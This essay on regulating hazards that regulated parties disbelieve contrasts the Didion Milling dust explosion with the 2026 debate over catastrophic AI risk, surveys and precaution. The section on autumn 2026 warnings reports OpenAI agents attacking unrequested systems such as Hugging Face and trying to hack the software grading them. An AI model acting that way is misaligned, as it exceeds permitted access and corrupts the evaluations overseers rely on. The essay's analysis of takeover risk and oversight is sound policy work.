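# Regulating a hazard that many of the regulated parties sincerely disbelieve

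## What changes when the people bound by a rule do not believe in the danger

With most safety rules, the people who write them and the people who must obey them agree that the danger exists, and they argue about how much to spend on it. But sometimes a company, a profession or a government has to obey a rule against a harm that its leaders sincerely believe will not happen. Disputes of this kind have arisen over ozone-depleting chemicals, genetically modified crops, climate change and research on dangerous viruses, and one is now arising over artificial intelligence. Leaders of some frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, and of some governments doubt that advanced AI could cause mass deaths, comparable damage or a permanent loss of human control. Rules against that catastrophic risk have to cover them too. What could make them see such rules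 as legitimate, and what could make them comply?

### Two mill owners under one rule

Suppose two people each own a corn mill, and one fears a dust explosion while the other is sure that none can happen. If a spark ignites fine corn dust hanging in the air of a closed space, the dust burns fast enough to burst the equipment around it. The blast then shakes loose the dust on beams and floors, which explodes too. Both owners answer to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. According to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), OSHA's rules require grain mills to clean regularly so that dust does not build up.

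On a good day, an inspector may find the same swept floors in a mill whose managers believe dust can explode and in one whose managers do not. The difference shows elsewhere, as it did at Didion Milling's plant in Cambria, Wisconsin, where dust explosions killed five workers and injured fourteen on the night of May 31, 2017. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, concluded that the company had wrongly believed dust explosions could not happen there. Its report, *Fatal Combustible Dust Explosions at Didion Milling Inc* (2023), quotes a manager who "never had fear of an explosion occurring". Didion disagrees with much of the Board's account but accepts that corn dust ignited inside the process equipment, according to Powder & Bulk Solids' *CSB Releases Final Report on Fatal Dust Explosion at Didion Milling Facility*.

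When an owner does not believe in a danger, the regulator first loses the owner's voluntary effort. In 2013 OSHA inspectors warned Didion that one of its dust collectors had no device to stop a blast from traveling back through the ducts into the mill. The grain standard did not require one, so OSHA sent a letter of recommendations instead of a citation. An owner who feared an explosion would have treated the letter as free expert advice. The Board found no evidence that Didion acted on it, and OSHA had no procedure for checking. Four years later the fire spread through the connected dust collection systems.

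Candid reporting is also lost when people do not believe in the danger. In the five years before the disaster, the Didion mill had several fires and smoldering incidents, including a 2013 flash fire that engulfed an employee. The Board found that Didion came to treat these incidents as normal and never investigated them thoroughly, though each would have shown a worried owner where the next fire might start. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Corn Milling Company Officials Sentenced to Federal Prison* describes a conspiracy among managers to falsify the log of dust cleanings, and the company itself pleaded guilty to falsifying its sanitation and environmental logs.

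Finally, care suffers in places that inspectors cannot see. Didion had no program for cleaning or inspecting the inside of its ducts, and deposits in them carried a local fire through the buildings. When workers smelled smoke that night, they spent about half an hour looking for its source while the mill kept running. Nobody ordered an evacuation until they saw flames. The Board blamed habit, since people had learned from years of small fires not to treat smoke as an emergency.

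One accident, studied because it ended badly, cannot show how often disbelief leads to any of this, but it helps define some terms. *Compliance* means doing what the rule requires, and a mill could comply fully with the grain standard without testing its dust or analyzing where an explosion might start. *Paper compliance* means meeting the letter of a rule while doing little about the hazard behind it. Didion's managers came close to this with a fire code that was going to require a hazard analysis. Senior managers and one of the owners had heard of the requirement in 2014, but when the environmental manager raised it again in 2016, managers focused in their emails on the deadline, which was still about two and a half years away. The false log is an example of *evasion*, which means breaking a rule in secret, relabeling an activity so that the rule no longer applies, or moving the activity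 elsewhere.

### Hazard, risk and precaution

A *hazard* is something that could cause harm. The *risk* is how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. People can disbelieve in either, and under questioning they may shift from denying one to denying the other. In 2010 Didion's management told OSHA that its dust was not combustible, then conceded that it might be under certain conditions. The company later tried to prove that its particles were too large, or too thinly spread, to explode. That is a claim about risk, and an inspector would find it much harder to refute by igniting a sample than the claim that the dust was not combustible.

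Corn dust is an easy case in one respect, because the science is old. The Board alone has investigated eight combustible dust accidents since 2003, which killed 40 people. Harder disputes concern harms that have not happened yet, or whose causes researchers only partly understand. A *precautionary rule* restricts an activity before anyone has shown to most people's satisfaction that it is harmful. The usual justification is the precautionary principle, which has a weak form and a strong one.

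The weak form of the precautionary principle appears in Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under Principle 15, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation when there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. Percival points out in *Risk, Uncertainty and Precaution* that this settles little. It rules out one argument for delay but leaves open how strict a rule should be.

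The standard text for the strong form is a statement by 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others, published in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) by the Science and Environmental Health Network, which convened the meeting. The statement drops the requirement that the damage be serious or irreversible, does not mention cost-effectiveness, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The weight of that burden depends on what the proponent has to show. Sachs, a law professor who defends the strong form, would require chemical makers to show that their products pose no significant risk to health or the environment, which is less than proving them harmless.

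American air pollution law shows the effect of shifting the burden of proof. Goldstein and Carruth (2003), in *Implications of the Precautionary Principle for Environmental Regulation in the United States*, recount that the EPA once had to establish the danger of each hazardous air pollutant before regulating it, and in eighteen years it listed eight substances. In 1990 Congress wrote 189 chemicals into the statute, and a company that wants one removed must now supply the scientific data. When data are lacking, a listed chemical therefore stays regulated, whereas under the old law it would have gone unregulated.

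Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, treats the weak and strong forms of the principle as ends of a continuum. He calls the weak form a truism, useful mainly against people who demand unambiguous evidence. He rejects the strong form as paralyzing, because regulation and inaction both create risks, so a principle that forbids risk forbids everything. Percival answers that Sunstein is attacking a straw man, since no serious proponent wants to ban whatever might conceivably do harm. They disagree partly about which of two errors to fear more. Vogel (2003), in *The politics of risk regulation in Europe and the United States*, describes regulators as weighing false negatives, in which they clear something that later proves harmful, against false positives, in which they restrict something that later proves safe.

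Neither form of the precautionary principle resolves the dispute with a sincere disbeliever. The weak form, in the Rio text, applies "where there are threats", and the disbeliever thinks there is no threat. Telling them that uncertainty does not excuse delay does not answer their objection, because they are certain there is none. The strong form does bind them, but it makes them prove something they consider obvious, at their own expense, to officials whose fears they think imaginary. Even Sunstein's version of the strong form needs some threshold of scientific plausibility before it applies, and the parties can fight over that threshold just as they fought over the hazard.

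### Three grounds for opposing a rule

People who resist a safety rule may disbelieve in the hazard, believe in the hazard but doubt the remedy, or accept both but not want to pay. Public argument tends to confuse these three positions. Didion's record contains all of them. The claim that the dust was too coarse to explode showed disbelief in the hazard. During the rebuilding, the company's leaders wrote that "costly engineering controls" were not the only answer and that good habits and procedures also mattered, which was partly doubt about the remedy. Some years earlier, when the insurer asked for fire suppression on a dryer and its dust collector, an executive replied, "Only if it is not costly and adds value." Two days before the fatal explosions, a burning ember reached that dust collector and badly damaged it.

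Doubt about the remedy should be considered separately from other kinds of doubt, because it is often the best informed. Goldstein, a physician and dean of a school of public health, had no doubt that toxic air pollutants were dangerous, but he and Carruth argued that the 1990 law could harm public health by freezing control technology at the level the regulations described and drawing attention away from the pollutants that mattered most.

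The three grounds for opposition call for different responses. Evidence may persuade someone who disbelieves in the hazard, but it won't persuade someone who objects to the cost. A rule that sets a safety target and lets the company choose how to reach it can satisfy a critic of the remedy, but it is dangerous when the owner thinks there is no hazard. Subsidies and fines address cost. A regulator who mistakes the reason for opposition will probably use the wrong instrument.

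### Sincere doubt and strategic doubt

*Sincere disbelief* is the judgment, held in private as well as in public, that a hazard does not exist or is negligible. *Strategic doubt* is doubt that someone voices in public to delay a rule while privately believing the hazard is real. Goldstein and Carruth call industry's requests for more study an "all-too-familiar ploy" and note that even failed challenges to the science can delay a rule by years. People can also invoke a danger for strategic reasons, as in Sunstein's example of European farmers who appeal to precaution to keep out American competitors growing genetically modified crops. Nobody can observe a belief, so an outsider has to rely on signs, and four are useful.

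Private documents are the most obvious evidence of what a company believes, because people write more freely when they expect no outside reader. Exxon's internal research on climate change is the best-known example. Didion's documents are mixed evidence. The company's long effort to show that its dust could not explode looks sincere. But it had classified its milling areas as places where combustible dust could create an explosive atmosphere if something went wrong, and its executives had discussed fitting suppression devices to the ducts. The Board concluded that some of the leadership may have recognized the hazard.

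Disbelief is harder to fake when acting on it means risking one's own safety. Someone who secretly fears an explosion will usually find a reason to stay out of the building. The workers who walked toward the smoke at Didion risked their lives, and there is no reason to doubt that they thought it was harmless. An executive who turns down a suppression system risks other people's safety and saves money, so disbelief and thrift explain the refusal equally well.

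Sincere doubters can also usually name the evidence that would change their minds, while strategic doubters ask for more research without saying clearly what findings would be enough. Didion named a test in 2012, when it told its insurer that it would sample its product, measure flow rates and, if necessary, install suppression systems. The Board found no sign that anyone took the samples.

Companies respond differently when evidence of a hazard arrives. DuPont, the usual example of a company that changed course, abandoned the ozone-depleting chemicals it had long defended, though its motives remain in dispute. Didion did not change its equipment after a flash fire burned an employee in 2013 and OSHA objected to the company's safety calculations the same year. Even after the mill had collapsed, a member of management told the Board that combustible dust was not to blame, because the mill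 had been clean. That could have been a legal position, since the company faced possible prosecution and lawsuits, but it could equally have been a sincere belief.

Claims of ignorance need the same caution, because honest disbelief and concealment can apparently occur in the same workplace. Several Didion employees, including the vice president of operations, told investigators they had not known of OSHA's earlier findings. A jury later convicted the vice president of obstructing OSHA's inquiry with false and misleading sworn statements. Those statements concerned his knowledge of explosion hazards and earlier fires, according to World Grain's *Federal jury convicts current, former Didion Milling officials*.

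Sincere disbelief and self-interest can also occur in the same person. In *motivated reasoning*, a person wants a conclusion and, without noticing, scrutinizes the evidence for it less than the evidence against it. Didion's safety calculations look like an example. Dust explodes only above a certain concentration in air, and the company had a structural engineer calculate the concentrations inside its equipment, which came out reassuringly low. OSHA pointed out that dust collectors clean their fabric filters with pulses of air, which release a cloud of dust that can briefly bring the concentration near the filter close to or above the explosive level. The calculation did not appear to account for this, but Didion still relied on it as its reason for not installing protection. This could happen without anyone lying, because people at the company only had to check the reassuring result less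 carefully than they checked an unwelcome letter.

Ordinary habits of mind also make disbelief easier. Sunstein describes the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind, and observes that it leaves some hazards, such as heat waves, with little public attention. An owner whose mill has never exploded has no example of his own to recall. Penalties for lying deter people who only pretend to doubt the danger, but they have little effect on people who have persuaded themselves it isn't real. If the price of a safeguard contributes to the disbelief, a cheaper safeguard may weaken that disbelief when further argument would not.

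### Why a doubter might comply anyway

People who do not believe in a hazard may still follow the rule, since fear of the hazard is only one reason to obey. *Motivation for Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Winter and May, 2001), a study of Danish farmers, distinguishes three motives. The first is calculation, in which people compare the cost of obeying with the likely penalty. The second is duty, the sense that one ought to obey, either because it is the law or because the rule has a good purpose. The third is social pressure, the wish to be well regarded by inspectors, neighbors, customers and colleagues.

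Duty and social pressure turned out to matter as much as calculation in getting people to comply, and coercion by inspectors could backfire. That gives some hope for rules that doubters must follow, but disbelief weakens each motive. Owners who don't believe in the danger leave their own losses from an accident out of the calculation and count only the penalty. Their sense of duty is reduced to respect for law in general, because they feel no duty to serve a purpose they think is imaginary. Social pressure may even discourage compliance where a whole industry shares the doubt.

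Didion's later history shows that a company can comply whether or not it believes in the danger. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2026), which cannot issue fines, announced in August that Didion, unresponsive at first, had carried out all nine of the Board's recommendations, including new engineered safeguards and hazard analyses by outside experts. It is not known whether anyone at Didion changed their mind. An explosion vent opens whatever the owner believes, but belief matters more for tasks that someone has to remember, such as cleaning a duct.

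Respect for law in general depends on *legitimacy*, meaning that even people who think a decision is wrong accept the rule-maker's right to make it. Vogel cites the view that the acceptable level of risk is a normative decision for elected and accountable institutions. On that view, a mill owner who doesn't believe in the hazard is still bound by the rule, just as a confident driver is still bound by a speed limit. The owner may not accept this argument, and it is weaker among states, which have no common legislature.

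There are four competing views on what to do. The first is to wait, and bind people only when the evidence is strong enough to persuade a fair-minded doubter. The second is to leave beliefs alone and change the incentives, through penalties or side payments (benefits such as money or trade access in return for accepting a rule). The third is to rely on fair procedure, whose defenders expect people to obey decisions they think mistaken if they had a real hearing and trust the body that decided. The fourth is to write rules that believers and doubters can each accept for their own reasons, without first settling who is right about the danger.

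## The doubters' case for waiting for proof, and the case against waiting

Waiting for better evidence has powerful supporters in AI policy. In late 2026 they included the president of the United States and the head of Nvidia, whose chips run much of the AI industry. Some researchers with long records in the field also favor waiting. These supporters doubt different things, and few of them say AI is harmless.

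### Who doubts, and what they doubt

The most absolute number comes from Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who told CBS News in September that there was "a 0% chance" of the world ending in 2030 (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). He gave no figure for later years or for lesser disasters. Huang called concerns about AI safety legitimate but objected to "doomsday narratives" as unscientific. He sees safety as mainly an engineering problem and thinks companies should answer for harm under existing law before lawmakers write new rules for AI.

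Huang had sounded more accommodating a few weeks earlier. When President Donald Trump telephoned him onstage at the All-In Summit, a technology conference, and called fear of AI a hoax, Huang did not adopt the word, and he said that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt it was out of control. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, sees a reversal in the September interview, where Huang urged the industry to go as fast as it could whatever anyone else did. But Dina was working from an excerpt, and Hong's later account includes the qualification "but not faster than we should". Huang's tone hardened more than his position did, since in both versions the company itself judges when it is going too fast.

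Trump attacks the people who give the warnings more than the warnings themselves. On September 14 he dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). He rejected a slowdown because of competition with China, saying "whoever wins AI, wins", as quoted by Hendrix in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (2026). In the same remarks he allowed that "we can put guardrails", and later that month he signed a voluntary safety accord with AI companies. His position mixes disbelief in the hazard with an objection to the effects of a slowdown. A president who feared losing to China would probably resist a slowdown even if he believed the warnings.

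Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, the technique behind today's systems, has a more developed argument. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) sets out the premises of the case he made on the Lex Fridman podcast in 2024. LeCun expects superhuman systems to emerge gradually, leaving time to improve each version. He also expects that an AI trying to manipulate people will have to get past their own AI assistants, which will work like spam filters. He argues that breakthroughs will spread quickly through the industry, so nobody will hold a decisive lead for long, and that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), in a list compiled from secondary sources, gives his estimate of the risk as below 0.01%.

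Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the fullest academic case for doubt in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades. They separate progress in AI methods from the slower work of building products and the even slower work of changing how hospitals, banks and armies operate. They also distinguish a system's intelligence from its power to affect the world, and they think people can limit that power through auditing, monitoring and restrictions on what a system may do. They worry about accidents, misuse and inequality, but they classify a takeover by misaligned AI (AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend) as speculative, because nobody yet knows whether the risk is above zero.

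### The warnings of autumn 2026

The warnings that Huang and Trump rejected came largely from inside the industry. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wanted the option to slow down but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

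On September 8 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and announced it online. He wrote that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", in a thread that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces in part. He added that executives soften their language for the press. Soon afterwards Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, said he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also spoke up, putting the chance of extinction at 10% or more and calling that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

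In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives two reasons for slowing down. The essay was published on Saturday, September 12, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). Amodei writes that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the software that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

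Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei did not propose halting model training.

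Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favorably. According to Hong, Altman had previously argued that regulation would hinder AI companies. He did so despite already believing in the danger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes a line he wrote in 2015, before OpenAI existed, calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

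By mid-September China was calling the appeal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Yet in November 2023, at an AI safety summit in Britain, China had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warns that the most capable AI models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and lists problems of control among the causes. So a government can acknowledge a hazard and still suspect a rival's motives for warning about it.

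### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Huang told CBS that the people giving the warnings "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", and he suspected they wanted relief from laws that already apply to them. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) describes three versions of this suspicion. In one, companies advertise their products by calling them dangerously powerful. In another, talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms such as plagiarism. The most popular is regulatory capture, in which large companies persuade the government that only they can handle the technology safely, and the resulting rules shut out smaller rivals.

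Alexander replies first that experts outside the companies are just as worried. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, have both campaigned about the danger, and Hinton left Google to do it. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and risked losing equity worth $2 million by refusing to sign a promise not to criticize the company. Coxon probably gave up millions to speak out.

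Alexander also points out that Amodei was debating how superintelligence might destroy humanity in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he was talking publicly about getting companies to cooperate on safety. He could not have been plotting to boost Anthropic's share price eight years before the company opened. Alexander thinks such a plot would be "incredibly dumb" as a business strategy in any case.

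This is good evidence that the fear is real, by the same standard that makes an owner's sacrifices better evidence of belief than his statements. It is weaker evidence for the proposed remedy, because an executive can honestly fear a catastrophe and still prefer the safeguard that costs his company least. Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine but asks why the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed to slow the race. Amodei presents coordinated pacing as a way for developers to do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the two companies seemed to be seeking public favor and trying to set the terms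 of their own safety protocols.

Motive is a poor guide to the hazard, because the doubters have interests too. Nvidia sells more chips when developers build faster, and LeCun runs an AI company that Alexander values at $3 billion, though neither fact makes their arguments wrong.

### What the surveys asked

Surveys collect opinions from people with less at stake, although the results depend heavily on who answered and what outcome they had in mind. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the latest round, whose respondents had all published at leading AI venues. Most were academics without a company affiliation, Alexander says, and 72% wanted a higher priority for AI safety research. They answered in 2024, before both the acceleration that Amodei describes and the swarm incident,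 and Alexander thinks the figures would be higher now. In November, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping frontier development, though some may have had reasons other than catastrophe, such as jobs.

The previous round drew more criticism. In October 2023 Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, collected answers from 2,778 researchers. In one of several versions of the extinction question, 1,321 people estimated how likely it was that progress in AI would end in "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, this kind of framing inflates the danger, because merely asking for a probability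 may suggest that the risk is serious. People who worry about AI may also be more willing to answer a survey about it. Grace's team checked for this kind of bias and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, but nobody can know whether those who didn't respond were equally worried.

Selection can change the answer greatly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience for a public event on AI risk at Harvard, asked an adapted version of the question beforehand, gave a mean answer of 50.5%, about three times that of the AI researchers. These people had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, which probably explains much of the difference.

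*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used a different method, a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The panel had 272 experts from 37 countries, and the three rounds ran from September to November 2025. Participants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions on AI governance and risk. The researchers recruited them through direct invitations, colleagues' referrals, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Of the 826 experts whose invitations the researchers could track, 163 completed the survey.

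Each expert spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for every risk in which they claimed expertise. *Catastrophic* meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to democratic norms. This threshold is far short of extinction, and the panel gave even false information a 12.8% chance of reaching it. Saeri and colleagues warn that volunteers for such a study may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to give higher odds of extreme outcomes than practiced forecasters do. In tournaments with a stricter threshold, such as 800 million deaths, forecasters have given estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030.

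| Who gave the estimate | Outcome | Deadline | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang, September 2026 | End of the world | 2030 | 0% |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None stated | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None stated | More than half said at least 10% |
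| Saeri and colleagues' panel, late 2025 | Catastrophic harm from AI with dangerous capabilities, if nobody adds safeguards | 2030 | Mean 21.5% |
| The same panel | The same harm, if companies and governments take cost-effective measures | 2030 | Mean 12% |
| Dario Amodei, by 2025 | Something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilization | None stated | 10–25% |

Someone could agree with Huang about 2030 and with the Delphi panel about dangerous capabilities without contradiction, so a regulator who wants to know whether a company's leaders disbelieve in the hazard has to specify the harm and the date. None of these numbers measures a frequency. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that AI is a throw of dice with fixed odds, because the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern the technology.

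### The premises on which the sides part

Surveys measure how much people disagree but reveal little about why. Koçak and colleagues looked for reasons for the disagreement in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026. They used language models to break each guest's argument into premises and sort these into claims about present facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgments. They then paired optimists with pessimists and looked for premises on which the two contradicted each other.

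Koçak and colleagues examined 7,526 pairs of arguments about existential risk that reached incompatible conclusions. They counted only root disagreements, those that would remain if the two people settled everything else. Of these, 40.1% were about cause and effect and 25.7% were about forecasts, both well above the shares expected from the mix of premises. Another 19.0% were about present facts, about half the expected share, and only 11.1% were about value judgments.

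LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what the technology can do now. They disagree about whether capabilities will grow gradually enough for safety work to keep pace, and whether a world with many well-behaved AI systems could recover from a failure. LeCun points out that people have always developed countermeasures, and Yampolskiy answers that this record includes only disasters that people survived.

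Podcast guests are not a random sample, and what they say on air may differ from what they privately think. The language models could also have misread them, although two human reviewers who checked 200 of the extracted arguments had no reservations about 196. An earlier project that brought opposing experts together for months of structured discussion reached a similar diagnosis, and the experts' views converged little. So better information about the present does not settle the dispute, even though it looks factual in the sense that future events will settle it.

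That is partly encouraging for rule-makers, because two parties who both want to avoid extinction have more room for agreement than two parties with opposed values. But Koçak and colleagues warn that disagreements over forecasts may turn into conflicts of identity. Trump's talk of a conspiracy could push Americans in that direction. Hendrix reports that in five national polls in 2026, 55% to 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down, and that Democrats were more wary than Republicans in every poll that gave results by party.

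### The argument for waiting

Much of the case for waiting holds even for someone who thinks the risk is above zero. It is hard to write a useful rule against a harm that nobody has seen, because lawmakers have to guess at its cause, and if they guess wrong they restrict the wrong thing. Amodei accepts a version of this argument. He thinks the 2023 proposals for a pause made little sense at the time, because models could not yet act as agents or deceive anyone in a significant way, and researchers would have had little to study during one. A doubter can ask whether people will say the same about 2026. Even the Delphi panel offers little help with writing such a rule, since Saeri and colleagues did not ask which safeguards work.

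A misdirected rule still costs money. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can hire a department to run evaluations and write reports, but a start-up or a university laboratory may have to give up. Narayanan and Kapoor think that policies designed to keep powerful models in a few hands also make society more fragile, because they concentrate power and create single points of failure. Some believers in AI risk share that worry. Saeri and colleagues' panel ranked the centralization of power among the five most severe risks, with an 18% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 if nobody adds safeguards, so a rule meant to prevent a different catastrophe could contribute to this one.

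If Amodei is right about AI's benefits, slowing its development by a year would also mean that some people die who would have lived. He expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. Doubters consider these deaths nearly certain and the catastrophe conjecture. Trump adds that the United States would lose its lead over China, because he expects China not to slow down.

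Regulating before there is proof can also damage the regulator's credibility. If officials impose expensive limits and no disaster follows, companies will take the next warning less seriously, even if it has better evidence behind it. Amodei's fear about a swarm taking over the internet carries this risk because the period he gave ends in September 2027. He said only that a swarm could become capable of it, but few people will remember that. A year without a takeover won't prove him wrong, since a successful precaution and a false alarm look the same from outside. Similarly, a mill owner who installs an explosion vent and never has an explosion can't tell whether the danger was real.

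Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should build *resilience*, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. They would put defenses at the points attackers target. Email filters and browser warnings stop fraudulent messages whichever model wrote them, and software companies can use AI to find their own weaknesses before attackers do. Governments can require the reporting of AI incidents, protect whistleblowers and fund research on the risks. These measures help whether AI advances quickly or slowly, so on this view governments can adopt them before the dispute over AI's future is settled and delay only the restrictions.

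### The evidence dilemma and the case against waiting

Relying on resilience is harder to defend when recovery might be impossible. In the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and a large international panel call the general problem of deciding when to act the *evidence dilemma*. Governments that act on limited evidence may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, they may be unprepared when the harm arrives, or too late to prevent it. Every risk regulator faces these two possible errors, but rapid progress in AI makes the dilemma worse because researchers may still be gathering evidence on one generation of models when the next replaces it.

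A simple calculation separates the assumptions behind the two choices. Suppose a rule costs *C* and would fully prevent a loss of *L*. Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real, and *q* the chance that a real danger gives clear warning in time to adopt the rule later. Acting now costs *C* whatever happens. Waiting costs, on average,

*p* × [*q* × *C* + (1 − *q*) × *L*].

If a clear warning will certainly come in time (*q* = 1), waiting is cheaper however large the loss, because the government pays for the rule only when it needs it. If no warning will come (*q* = 0), the government should act whenever *C* is less than *p* × *L*. With *p* at 5%, the median answer from the 2023 survey, and a 90% chance of timely warning, acting now is better if the loss is more than about 190 times the cost of the rule. If the chance of warning is 50%, the threshold drops to 39 times.

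LeCun's confidence therefore depends on his very low *p* and on the high *q* implied by his belief in gradual progress. Someone who accepted his *p* but saw only a 50% chance of timely warning would still act if the loss were about 20,000 times the cost, as the loss from human extinction might well be. Doubters object that with a large enough loss, this reasoning justifies almost any rule against almost any imagined danger. That objection is serious, and the formula doesn't resolve it. The formula also assumes that the rule works, and many people who believe in the hazard doubt that it does.

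Some evidence bears on whether warnings will come in time, but both sides can cite it. Amodei treats the attack by OpenAI's agents as a warning of worse to come. A doubter can reply that it hurt nobody and did little economic damage, and that developers learned from it, which is how LeCun expects safety to improve. Managers at Didion Milling drew similar comfort from small fires for years. But small fires do not always precede an explosion, and nobody can tell in advance which ones will. The attack does weaken one of Narayanan and Kapoor's reassurances, because slow adoption by hospitals and banks offers little protection against agents that attack outside systems while their developer is running them.

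Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a high standard of proof also favors the companies. Developers know the most about how their models behave, and they choose what to publish. People employed or funded by the industry do much of the research. Even honest researchers find familiar, measurable harms easier to document than unprecedented ones, so a regulator who acts only on established findings will systematically neglect the unprecedented harms. The paper notes that tobacco companies in the 1960s and oil companies in the 1980s called for more evidence in order to delay regulation. The same demand from a sincere doubter delays regulation just as long, even though the motive is different.

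Casper and his colleagues still want policy to follow evidence, but they conclude that the first rules should produce that evidence. They list fifteen goals for such rules, including registering models, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and letting independent assessors examine the systems. Narayanan and Kapoor ask for several of the same things, although they expect the results to be reassuring. Amodei's embedded evaluators would serve a similar purpose. A doubter gives up relatively little by accepting these duties. If lawmakers had agreed in advance on what would count as proof, the findings could later activate a stricter rule. This arrangement is known as a trigger rule.

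But disclosure rules cannot produce every kind of evidence. Research may show whether capabilities are growing gradually, since developers can compare each model with the last. It is much harder to test whether society could recover from a very large failure, because all the successful recoveries so far have followed smaller ones. Companies also have to look for trouble before they can report it, and a developer that thinks the danger is imaginary has little reason of its own to pay for a thorough search.

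## The view that incentives can replace belief

A government can give a company a reason to look for danger when the company has none of its own. A developer that would lose customers or pay a heavy fine for skipping a safety test will run the test even if its leaders think it pointless. On this view, regulators waste their time trying to change minds. Tax offices collect money from people who think the government spends it badly, and a safety regulator could likewise get companies to clean ducts they don't believe are dangerous.

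### When obeying pays

The economist Gary Becker gave this view its standard form in his 1968 essay *Crime and Punishment* (reprinted as Becker, 1974). He assumes that people break a law when they expect to gain more from doing so than from spending their time and money on something else. In his theory, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different gains and losses. Becker meant the theory to cover tax evasion, white-collar crime and traffic violations as well as robbery, and he did not assume that offenders calculate quickly or know everything.

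The same reasoning gives a condition for a company that faces a safety rule. Let *c* be the cost of complying, *p* the company's estimate of the probability of a disaster, and *L* what the company itself would lose in one. Complying removes a share *r* of that risk. If the company breaks the rule, the regulator has a chance *d* of catching it, and imposes a penalty *F* if it does. Complying may also bring other gains, *m*, such as access to a market that shuts out violators.

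A company that complies pays *c*, receives *m* and still expects to lose (1 − *r*) × *p* × *L* from disasters. A company that breaks the rule expects to lose *p* × *L* from disasters and *d* × *F* in penalties. Complying is at least as cheap when

*c* ≤ *r* × *p* × *L* + *d* × *F* + *m*.

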